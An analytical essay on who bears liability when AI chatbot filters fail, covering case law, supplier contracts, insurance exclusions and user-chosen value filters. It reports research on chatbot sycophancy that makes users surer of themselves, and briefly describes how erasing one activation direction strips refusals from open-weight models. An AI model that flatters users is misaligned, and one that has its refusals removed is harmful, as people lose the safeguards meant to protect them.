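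Ten years later the same court dealt with that problem in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*. Malwarebytes had labelled programs from Enigma, a direct competitor, as potentially unwanted. The court held that the law does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 it also let Enigma sue for false advertising over words such as "malicious" and "threat". If a model developer bought a filter company and the filter began to block a rival's AI agents, the rival would probably cite this case.

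It's uncertain how far the law would protect the supplier of an AI filter. The protection seems fairly strong when a filter wrongly blocks something. The provision doesn't require the blocked material to come from a human, and for an independent supplier the model's answer is somebody else's material anyway. But the law covers only services and software that give many users access to a server. Kaspersky met this test because its program fetched regular updates, but a guard model that runs entirely on the bank's computers might not meet it.

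A supplier's argument for immunity under Section 230 is weaker when its filter lets something harmful through. The person it failed to protect is complaining about material that nobody restricted, whereas the plaintiffs in both *Zango* and *Enigma* were companies whose products had been blocked. The supplier could reply that it is still being sued for providing a filter. A supplier whose software writes part of an answer may also count as an author of that answer, and Section 230 does not protect authors from claims about their own words.

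### New laws and bills

Two US Senate bills from 2025 also address AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would let people sue AI developers for defective products, and would hold deployers liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill, as introduced, has separate rules for companies that supply only a filter.

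Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out Air Canada's argument, but the companies can still blame one another. A Texas law that took effect the same month gives companies a defence if they find their own violations through testing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so it doesn't decide what an injured customer receives.

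### Does buying a filter show care?

If a customer sues a bank over a filter's failure, both sides can use the bank's purchase of the filter as evidence. The bank's lawyers will say that it was a sensible precaution, while the customer's lawyers will say that buying a filter for suicidal messages shows the bank knew its chatbot might answer them badly.

This argument matters little under the EU's product rules, because whether the chatbot was defective does not depend on how careful the bank was. It matters a great deal in negligence cases, but the bank's knowledge would usually be easy to prove anyway, because researchers have published so much about chatbots' failures. A bank with no filter would have to explain why it ignored a well-known danger, so buying one is almost certainly safer, both in court and in practice.

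Following industry practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Most other tug owners hadn't fitted radios either, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

US courts sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution. Leaving it out is negligent if

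*B* < *P* · *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

The bank could use this to decide whether to add a second filter. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, a second filter stops 19 more harmful requests a day but wrongly blocks 9,890 more harmless ones. Suppose the filter costs €300 a day and each wrongful block causes a customer 10 cents' worth of trouble. The daily burden is then €300 + €989 = €1,289, or about €68 for each additional harmful request stopped. If a missed request causes less than €68 of harm on average, the bank can reasonably do without the second filter. The average harm could easily be higher for a chatbot that can make payments.

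The bank's own records may matter more than the purchase. If it rejected a stricter filter to save a twentieth of a second, as Uber did with one of the models it tested, or if its log showed the same attack succeeding every week since spring, a jury would probably find that more damaging than the lack of a second filter. US rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so a bank needn't be afraid to fix its filter. That protection doesn't cover warnings the bank received before the accident.

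### Who should pay?

Making the deployer liable for everything would be simplest for customers. They know the deployer, such as a bank, and it chooses the model, the filter and the settings. It can also refuse to launch a chatbot that it can't make safe. But a small business can't realistically test a filter or make a large supplier improve one. If the business goes bankrupt, the victim gets no compensation, and the supplier of the defective filter loses only one customer.

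Strict liability for the supplier would put the cost on the company best able to fix the filter for everyone. But the supplier would probably have to pay for harmful answers and not for wrongful blocks. Suppose the bank's first filter misses 50 harmful requests a day, each causing €10 of harm on average, so its supplier owes €500 a day. If the supplier makes the filter stricter, halving the misses but doubling the wrongful blocks from 9,990 to 19,980, it saves €250 a day. At 10 cents each, the extra blocks cost the bank's customers €999 a day, none of which the supplier pays.

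Strict liability could also reduce the number of suppliers. A start-up could cover €500 a day by charging a twentieth of a cent per request, but only large companies could pay even one multimillion-euro judgment over a death. Many of the free tools might disappear unless the law exempted them.

Joint liability, the EU's approach to injuries, protects the victim better than either. The victim can collect the full amount from any liable company that has the money, and the companies, which have the logs, can argue about who was to blame. But a firm that played a small part in the failure may have to pay for all of it if the others are insolvent. That seems acceptable for physical harm, because otherwise the victim, who had no part in choosing the filter, would bear the loss.

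Joint liability is harder to justify for a €200 mortgage charge, because three sets of lawyers would cost far more than the loss. The bank can refund the customer and recover the money from its suppliers if their contracts allow it. For ordinary financial losses, it makes more sense for the deployer to pay first.

A safe harbour would protect companies that use a certified filter or follow an agreed standard. Hyperdimensional describes a voluntary version as one plausible compromise, in which a company could ignore the standard if it accepted the ordinary legal risk. Small deployers would then know what counts as enough care, and there would still be room for better methods. The essay also warns that liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard losses too large to imagine.

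Today's tests are not good enough to justify complete immunity. The guard model that came first in Young's comparison did far worse on new prompts than on public ones, but a certificate based on the public prompts would still have protected the companies using it in court. A weaker rule would treat certification as evidence of care, and an injured person could rebut it by showing that the bank had ignored its own logs or chosen a filter unsuited to its customers.

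## How do contracts and insurance change who pays?

An injured customer may be able to collect from any of several companies, but the contracts between those companies determine which one ultimately bears the loss. Suppliers' standard terms leave most of that loss with the deployer, and insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from the ordinary policies a deployer might have relied on.

### What filter suppliers promise

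Amazon sells its filter under the general customer agreement of its cloud business, AWS (2026). AWS provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise that they will be error-free. If a service causes a loss, AWS owes at most what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or other indirect losses. Amazon charges separately for its filter, so the cap could be a small fraction of what the bank pays for its chatbot, though the bank could argue that the filter and the model are one service.

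The agreement also requires customers to defend AWS and cover its losses if an outsider sues it over their use of its services, and the liability cap doesn't apply. If the man who injured himself after a harmful reply sues Amazon as the maker of the filter, no contract can limit what Amazon owes him under the EU's product rules, but Amazon could try to recover the money from the bank.

Palo Alto Networks, the security company that bought Protect AI, offers somewhat better terms. Under its *End User License Agreement* (2025), the company must fix its online services or refund part of the fees if they don't work broadly as documented. It doesn't promise protection against every threat. The agreement caps its liability at $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is higher, except for death, injury, fraud or gross negligence. These exceptions would help the bank if a missed message led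 to an injury, but usually not if it led to a fraudulent payment.

Small suppliers promise very little. The *Terms of Service* (2024) of Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, state that its output may be inaccurate and that customers are solely responsible for checking it, with human review if necessary. This is little help to a bank that wants a filter so that people don't have to read every message. SafePrompt's *Terms of Service* limit the supplier's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is higher, explicitly including when an attack gets past the filter.

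These are standard terms, and a large bank can often negotiate better ones. Gray Swan requires a separate agreement anyway before a customer can use its service in a product for outsiders. But even large customers accept caps. CrowdStrike's lawyer said a cap limited the company's liability to Delta to less than $10 million.

### Copyright is the exception

Large AI companies accept much more responsibility for copyright claims. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend business customers who face copyright lawsuits over what its AI services produce, and to pay any judgment or settlement. AWS's service terms contain a similar indemnity, with no cap, for some of Amazon's own AI products. It covers Amazon's Nova models but not its filter or the models that other companies sell through its cloud. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also announced copyright indemnities in late 2023.

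Customers can lose this protection by switching off filters. AWS doesn't pay if the customer failed to enable the available filters, or if the infringement happened only because the customer modified the model. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets more detailed conditions. A customer whose application writes open-ended text must keep two Microsoft filters on, one that blocks copyrighted text and one that blocks attempts to trick the model. The customer must also instruct the model to avoid infringement, test the product for copied material and keep the results. To make a claim, the customer must prove it met all these conditions.

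The default settings didn't always meet them. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, both filters were off by default in 2024, so a customer who never changed the settings could have had no protection.

Conditions like these give customers a strong reason to keep a filter on, but they favour the company that writes them. If the bank replaced Microsoft's two filters with an independent supplier's, it would lose its protection against copyright claims, even if the independent filter were better. It could run both, but that would cause more delay and more wrongful blocks.

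None of these indemnities covers the false answer about the mortgage or the blocked report of a stolen card. Developers may be more willing to cover copyright claims because those depend largely on their own training data, whereas losses from bad advice depend on how the customer uses the model. AWS puts the whole risk of its payment service for AI agents on the customer, who must add suitable safeguards, such as human approval, and is solely responsible for any disputed transaction. AWS also forbids customers from deliberately bypassing safety filters, but it doesn't offer to pay for harm the filters fail to stop when customers comply.

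### What a $1 million cap does to safety

Suppose the bank has a 2% chance each year of losing $50 million in a fraud that its filter fails to stop. The supplier could cut that chance to 1% by spending $300,000 a year on better testing. This would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, which is more than the testing costs. But if the supplier's liability is capped at $1 million, the supplier itself would save an average of only $10,000 a year (1% of $1 million), so it has no financial reason to do the testing.

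| Most the supplier would owe | Where such a limit might apply | Supplier's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | SafePrompt's lowest cap | $1 |
| $200,000 | AWS, if the bank pays that much a year for the filter | $2,000 |
| $1 million | Palo Alto Networks' lowest cap | $10,000 |
| $30 million | A specially negotiated contract | $300,000 |
| $50 million | No cap | $500,000 |

The cap would have to be above $30 million before the spending paid for itself.

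A supplier with many similar customers has more reason to test than this calculation suggests. If the same testing protects 50 banks, each with its own $1 million cap, the supplier saves $500,000 a year and should do the testing. The cap still discourages larger improvements. Halving the risk at 50 banks is worth $25 million a year to the banks and the supplier together, but the supplier would spend no more than $500,000 on it. The cap also discourages work that helps only one customer, such as testing the filter against the bank's own rules on mortgages.

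Suppliers also have reputations to protect. If a $50 million failure would cost the supplier $29 million or more in lost business, the testing would pay for itself even with the cap. A loss that large is plausible for a company worth $300 million whose customers would hear about the failure, but less plausible for one that sells its filter as a small part of a firewall contract.

### When the bank can pay for more safety

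A cap needn't reduce safety if the bank can check the supplier's work and is willing to pay for it. With a $1 million cap, the bank bears the other $49 million, so halving the risk is worth $490,000 a year to it. The supplier needs at least $290,000, the cost of the testing minus the $10,000 it saves from the lower risk. At any price in between, both companies gain.

The bank can't check whether its yearly risk is 2% or 1%, because either way it would probably go decades without a loss. It could ask for proof of the extra testing, but a supplier can run many tests without making the filter better. If banks can't tell a good filter from a bad one, they won't pay extra for the good one, and suppliers that spend the $300,000 will lose business to cheaper rivals that don't.

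Some contracts make products harder to check. Palo Alto Networks bars its customers from publishing benchmark or comparison tests of its products, and a customer that breaks this rule loses the protection of the liability cap. The bank can still run private tests, but it can't learn from other banks' unpublished tests.

Bargaining also fails when much of the harm falls on people outside the contract. Suppose the $50 million loss is spread over thousands of customers, and the bank would have to repay only $20 million because most never claim. Better testing is then worth $190,000 to the bank and $10,000 to the supplier. The $200,000 total is less than the $300,000 cost, so they won't agree to it, although it would save $500,000 once the customers' losses are counted. A small shop that accepts standard terms by clicking a button can't bargain at all.

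### Who captures the benefit of a safer model?

An improvement that protects many customers creates another problem, because the company that makes it has to collect payment from each of them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses this with a mathematical model of one AI developer and several competing firms that use its technology. Safety failures cost the firms money, but not the developer. Events happen in this order:

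1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Training is measured in examples. In a simple version of the model, the total safety training in a firm's product is

*k* + √*n*

where *k* is the number of examples the firm adds and *n* is the number the developer used. The square root is there because a firm's own examples fit its needs better than general ones do. Tsoy allows other powers of *n* between 0 and 1.

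Suppose ten banks each want the equivalent of 120 examples of their own. An example costs a bank $20 and the developer $1. If the developer provides *n* examples, they replace √*n* of each bank's own and save it $20 · √*n*. The developer receives half of each bank's saving through its fees, so it chooses the *n* that maximizes 100√*n* − *n*, which is 2,500. Those examples replace 50 of each bank's own, so each bank adds 70. The banks and the developer spend $16,500 on examples in total.

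If the developer received the whole saving, it would use 10,000 examples and each bank would add only 20. The total cost would fall to $14,000, but the products would be no safer. The developer's underinvestment wastes money here but doesn't lower safety, because the banks make up the difference. If the developer trains so extensively that the banks add nothing, they no longer make up the difference, and underinvestment can make the products less safe.

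By contrast, Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profits, because a firm with lower accident costs can win business from its rivals.

Making the developer liable may change less than we would expect. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and safety spending and profits stay the same. New liability, such as an additional fine, can increase safety spending, but it also makes AI less profitable for everyone.

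This result differs from the cap example, in which moving liability to the supplier made it spend more, because the firms in Tsoy's model know how much safety training the developer has done when they agree on a fee. A bank that can't judge its filter can't reward the supplier for quality, so it matters much more which of them is liable.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use. The two bargain in advance over how to divide the revenue. In their model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. One plausible reason is that the developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist must meet the standard.

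Tsoy doesn't find this effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety spending, whether it applies to the developer or to the firms, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Weak rules could backfire, but whether they do depends on assumptions that nobody has tested against real companies.

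Neither model includes a separate middleware supplier, and Tsoy's leaves out catastrophic harm, so any regulator would be taking a risk by applying them to filters. A supplier that bargained for its own share of the benefit would probably leave less for the developer. A law that made every bank buy a filter but set no quality standard would also resemble the weak rule that worries Laufer and colleagues, because the developer could leave more of the work to the filter.

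### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could pay for losses that a supplier's liability cap leaves with the bank. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and Lyons (2026) says in *Arising Out of AI?* that it is ending.

In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) reports a description of them by Verisk, ISO's parent company, in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes general liability cover for physical injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Each of the other two removes part of that cover.

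*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year, but that count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

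A general liability policy wouldn't normally have paid for the €200 mortgage charge, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It might pay if a customer injured himself after a harmful reply, but the broadest exclusion would remove that cover. The bank would rely on professional liability insurance for bad advice, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading there too. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that other policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

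The exclusion could affect filter suppliers most. It applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and almost any injury claim against a filter supplier will involve something a chatbot wrote, so an insurer could refuse to pay even if the filter were only a list of forbidden words.

In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers make money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable. A blanket exclusion treats a bank with good safeguards the same as a bank with none, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

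Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one AI error can produce thousands of claims at once and there are few past losses to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 200 banks, each with a 1% chance of losing $50 million in a year. On average, it will pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $350 million only about once in a thousand years. If all the banks use the same filter, and the losses occur only when it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive.

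### Policies made for AI

About twenty years ago, Lyons writes, insurers similarly began to exclude cyber losses from ordinary policies, and a large market in separate cyber insurance followed. Insurance made for AI is still a specialist product. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment.

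American businesses have fewer options than this suggests. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no "admitted" product replaces the cover that the new exclusions remove. An admitted insurer has a state licence, and if it fails, a state fund usually protects its customers.

Some specialist insurers look at safeguards. Armilla assesses a system before covering it, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard for AI agents. A bank with no filter would presumably find such cover harder to get.

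Giving a discount for a particular filter is much harder. In the cap example, halving the risk should cut the fair premium for $50 million of cover from $1 million to $500,000, before the insurer's costs and profit. But the insurer would have to know that the filter halves the risk. If the insurer covered 100 banks with the better filter and 100 without, it would expect one loss in the first group and two in the second each year. Chance could easily produce that difference, or reverse it. So for years to come, insurers will have to rely more on tests of the filters than on claims data.

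### Could a small supplier pay?

Removing the liability cap does little good if the supplier can't pay the damages. A small supplier with $2 million that lost a $50 million lawsuit would pay 4% of the judgment and go bankrupt. Because it can't lose more than it has, the $300,000 of testing would save it only $20,000 a year on average, so it still has no financial reason to test.

Some start-ups have more assets to pay a judgment. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in 2026, though it could spend much of that long before any judgment. A victim is more likely to be paid if the supplier belongs to a large company, so the recent acquisitions may help victims somewhat. But a parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, and a buyer can keep the supplier as a separate company with few assets.

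A law could require suppliers to carry insurance. With $50 million of cover, a supplier that spent $300,000 on testing could save $500,000 on its premium, but only if the insurer could tell that the filter had improved. Otherwise the supplier would have no reason to spend the money, though victims would still be compensated. A fair premium of $1 million a year would also be too expensive for most start-ups, and volunteers who give away a guard model couldn't pay it.

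Making the deployer carry the insurance may be more practical. One policy could then cover the whole chatbot, whichever model and filter it uses, and a large deployer such as a bank could pay many claims from its own funds. But if a small shop's chatbot uses a free filter and contributes to a serious injury, and the shop's policy excludes AI, the victim may win in court and still receive almost nothing.

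## Can users choose their own value filters?

So far the bank has chosen the filter and its settings, and customers have had to accept them. A Muslim customer, for example, might want no suggestions of interest-bearing loans, which Islamic law forbids. She could write the rule herself or subscribe to a filter her mosque maintains. Software can already do most of this, and the large model developers allow much of it. But the bank could refuse, probably few customers would bother, and the choice is much harder to defend when one person makes it for another.

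### Can software follow a minority's rules?

The mosque would first have to decide what counts as interest. In a *murabaha*, a common form of Islamic home finance, the bank buys the house and resells it to the customer at a higher price, payable in instalments. Many scholars accept this, but critics say the mark-up is effectively interest. In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists, ruled against another product, organised *tawarruq*, but banks in several countries went on selling it. Whoever designs a filter labelled "Islamic" has to take sides in these disputes.

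A guard model that reads policies can then apply the mosque's rule, though not reliably. Such models did badly on the invented concepts in *SafePyramid*, but they should do better on murabaha because people have written about it online for decades.

Filters can also learn from a person's own judgements. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about online comments. When they tuned Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, to each person's ratings, it became 86% more accurate on average. A single standard for toxicity evidently suits many people badly.

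Researchers call the wider goal pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. If asked whether it is wrong to take out a mortgage, an "Overton" model would set out the range of reasonable views in one answer. A "steerable" model would answer from the viewpoint the user picked, which is what the Muslim customer wants. A "distributional" model, if asked many times, would give each view about as often as a given population holds it.

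Feng and colleagues built something close to middleware for this purpose in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). They attached small models, each trained on one community's writing, to a large general model. The large model only has to accept text, so the method also works with closed models. A community that the large model represents badly can add its own small model.

Without such help, models represent differing views poorly. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. A score of 1 would mean that the people holding each distinct viewpoint felt represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

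Guessing what an individual believes is harder still. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang and colleagues gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked them to predict other answers from the same person. The models were right 55–65% of the time. Newer models may do better.

But a guess has to be very accurate to be worth acting on. Suppose a share *q* of the bank's customers want interest-bearing loans left out. If the bank applies the majority's preference to everyone, it gets the wrong result for a share of customers equal to the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Guessing each customer's preference helps only if the share of wrong guesses is lower than that. If 5% of customers want the loans hidden, showing the loans to everyone fails that 5%, so a system that guesses from names or spending would have to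 be right more than 95% of the time to do better. Its wrong guesses would also insult some customers. The bank could instead ask each customer a single question.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, around five values, including harm minimization and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the "chain of command", which ranks whose instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in this ranking. OpenAI calls the bank a "developer" because the bank builds on its interface.

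| Level | Who can change the rule | Example for the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No customer of OpenAI | No help with biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | The bank | No recommending shares |
| User | The customer, by asking explicitly, if the bank allows it | Treating questions objectively |
| Guideline | The customer, even by implication | Tone and swearing |

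The Muslim customer can therefore ask for answers from an Islamic point of view, unless the bank has ruled that out. She has to ask because the model should not assume she wants a slant merely from a guess about what she would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a shift in factual stance should be visible to the person who gets it. This seems right, and it also avoids bad guesses.

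OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT, its own product, won't override anything above the guideline level. This presumably refers to tailoring the user didn't explicitly request. OpenAI encourages businesses that pay to use its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. It gives them wide freedom because it expects that those who are too restrictive "will be less competitive in an open market". That may be true of chatbot apps, which people can switch quickly, but few people will move a mortgage because their bank's chatbot won't accept a religious filter.

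Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the reasoning behind most of the behaviour the company wants from its model Claude and keeps "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes cases, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Within those limits, the constitution lets businesses adjust Claude's defaults and users adjust them further, as far as the business permits. For instance, a user can ask for blunter feedback, and a business can change the default of presenting contested political questions even-handedly. A business may narrow what Claude does for its users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it (Anthropic, *Claude's Constitution*).

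Both companies set a few fixed limits, then let the deployer choose, and leave the remaining choices to the user. For many people, that makes a separate filter unnecessary. Anyone can type "don't suggest interest-bearing loans" into ChatGPT's custom instructions at no extra cost. A separate filter is worth having if the model often fails to follow the instruction, or if the user would rather rely on her mosque to keep the rule up to date.

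The filter still has to connect to the chatbot somewhere. A browser extension can change what a person sees on a web page without the company's help, though Ethan Zuckerman's failed lawsuit against Meta left the legal position of such tools unclear. A desktop browser extension also can't change what the bank's phone app shows.

Open-weight models remove nearly all these limits. A user who runs one at home can rewrite its instructions, train it on religious texts or remove its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that erasing one pattern in a model's internal activations largely stopped it refusing harmful requests, a result that held across 13 open models. A licence can forbid such changes, but the software won't prevent them. Rules that nobody may switch off can therefore be enforced on companies that host models for others,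 but on hardly anyone else.

### Would people use them?

In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool for filtering abuse out of voice chat in video games. It gave players a slider for each kind of abuse, including misogyny. Some people were appalled that anyone might choose to hear a medium amount of misogyny, or that the victims had to do the filtering. One trans player was pleased because she could stop muting abusers one by one.

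In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how 24 social media users reacted to personal moderation controls. They built a simulated feed from posts that researchers had already rated for toxicity, and let participants adjust it with a word filter, an on-off switch and two kinds of slider. Participants talked through their choices as the feed changed.

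Many users resisted strict settings because they feared missing something relevant or wanted to hear people out even when the views were offensive. They found the control labels unclear and wanted to see examples of what a setting would remove. They also recognised that choosing settings takes work, and thought platforms and lawmakers should share the responsibility.

Jhaver and colleagues cite a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% said they would rather rely on a personal setting than on the platform's standard moderation for hate speech. But people are more likely to say they want a control in a survey than to look for one. On Bluesky, where such controls exist, most custom feeds have attracted almost no users.

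People with a specific need seem far keener. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed twelve people who can be badly upset by ordinary posts. One, recovering from binge eating, wanted to see his friends' posts but not the food in them. Another, grieving after a miscarriage, dreaded pregnancy announcements. A military veteran found any political content painful because it brought back the memory of being ordered to stand by while civilians were attacked.

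The researchers built a browser extension, DIY-MOD, that lets people describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid. It then blurs, repaints or rewrites that part of a post and leaves the rest unchanged. In two studies, users felt safer and more in control, and could take part in communities they had been avoiding. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that middleware usually offers a choice among presets that somebody else designed, and no supplier was likely to have made one for the veteran. Twelve volunteers recruited through phobia and trauma forums are too narrow a sample to show how many people would install such a tool, but the results suggest that people with phobias or trauma are likely users.

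For everybody else, the default setting probably matters most. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back. Of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks, 33% wanted to keep it.

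Europe has tried choice screens on a large scale. From 2010, under a settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft had to show Windows users a menu of rival web browsers. In 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million for leaving the menu out of a Windows update for more than a year, which affected some 15 million people. New EU rules brought similar screens to phones in March 2024. Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France afterwards. Mozilla has an interest in publicizing this, and few iPhone owners used Firefox before. Still, doubling would mean a great deal to a small supplier, even if it hardly changed the market leader's share.

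A menu of value filters would be harder to choose from than a menu of browsers. In a 2000 experiment, Iyengar and Lepper found that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. Later studies often failed to find such an effect, and a 2010 review of 50 experiments put the average effect close to zero. Large menus seem to discourage people from choosing mainly when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Both are likely with AI filters, since customers can't try one before choosing.

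The bank could do better by offering three or four presets, each with examples of answers it would change, and letting customers write their own rule. It could ask them to choose when the choice becomes relevant, such as when they first ask about mortgages. But whoever picks the presets and their order would have much of the power that the choice was meant to give customers.

### Should people be free to choose?

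The case for free choice is simple when a filter affects only the person who picked it. Reasonable people disagree about religion, swearing and what makes a good life, and a company in California has no special authority to settle these questions for a customer in Jakarta. OpenAI accepts part of this argument and wants its models to follow instructions even when some people disagree with the result, because otherwise the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

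Some people want a filter because they don't trust themselves. A recovering gambler who blocks betting tips on Monday may want to unblock them at 2 a.m. on Saturday. Respecting her choice could mean keeping the block in place. GamStop, a British scheme, bars people from online gambling sites at their own request for at least six months, and nobody can cancel the ban early. A filter with a similar minimum period would be more useful to her than one she could turn off at any time, but it would be oppressive if she had signed up by mistake.

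A more serious objection is that users may choose filters that make a chatbot agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A filter supplier that depends on subscriptions would quickly learn that flattery helps keep customers.

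OpenAI's new Spec contains a partial answer for the model that could also apply to filters. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. Similarly, a filter could be allowed to change an answer's tone or viewpoint as long as it kept warnings about consequences.

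The evidence on whether chosen filters would isolate people from other views is mixed. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on how polarised they were. Chatbots may differ because people ask them questions and treat the answers as information. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that people searched in a more one-sided way with a conversational AI system than with an ordinary search engine, and that the bias was stronger when the system shared their opinion. Reisman (2023), in *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*, concedes that chosen filters may sometimes trap people in bubbles, but hopes that many competing services could pool their users' reactions to identify good information. That would require suppliers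 to cooperate, and a mosque's filter in a banking app has no such reactions to pool.

Users should not be free to choose filters that let them harm other people. A man who wants a chatbot to help him track his former partner's movements would pick a filter with no privacy rule, and she would have no say in that choice.

### Where do mandatory safeguards end?

A natural compromise is to apply a few safeguards to everyone and let users choose the rest. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers. National or international rules would set limits for every system, the organisation providing the system would add its own, and users would personalise the system within those limits. They expected personalisation to make models more useful and give people more autonomy, but also to reduce their privacy, deepen their biases and perhaps make them dependent.

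OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements look much like this, except that the companies write most of the top tier themselves. Many of those rules are uncontroversial, such as the ban on helping with nerve gas.

Assisted dying is a harder case. Suppose a man with terminal cancer in Amsterdam asks a chatbot how to apply for euthanasia, which Dutch law allows under strict conditions. If the mandatory safeguards treat every request about ending one's life as a suicide risk, he gets a crisis line number instead of an answer. Many Dutch people would find that insulting, and the safeguards would build the view that nobody should choose death into software that neither he nor his doctor can change.

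Letting users choose how a filter treats assisted dying still requires a judgement about who may choose. If users can pick a filter that treats it as ordinary medical care, a depressed 19-year-old can pick it too. Dutch law can allow euthanasia for unbearable psychiatric suffering, while Canada has twice postponed extending its scheme to people whose only condition is a mental illness. Deciding whether the 19-year-old may use the filter means taking a position on assisted dying for mental illness.

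A narrower rule would help. The safeguards could block instructions for suicide but allow explanations of the legal procedure, and users could choose whether they also want, say, a Catholic view of it. I expect most people would accept this, but a Catholic hospital that runs a chatbot might not, since its chatbot would have to explain a procedure the hospital considers gravely wrong. OpenAI admits that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on values, and that greater intelligence won't settle the question.

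Even the boundary between values and style is disputed. In its October revision, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance on the principle that style should adapt to the user. Mowshowitz objects that the revision cut or played down passages about kindness and loving humanity, and that these were never matters of style.

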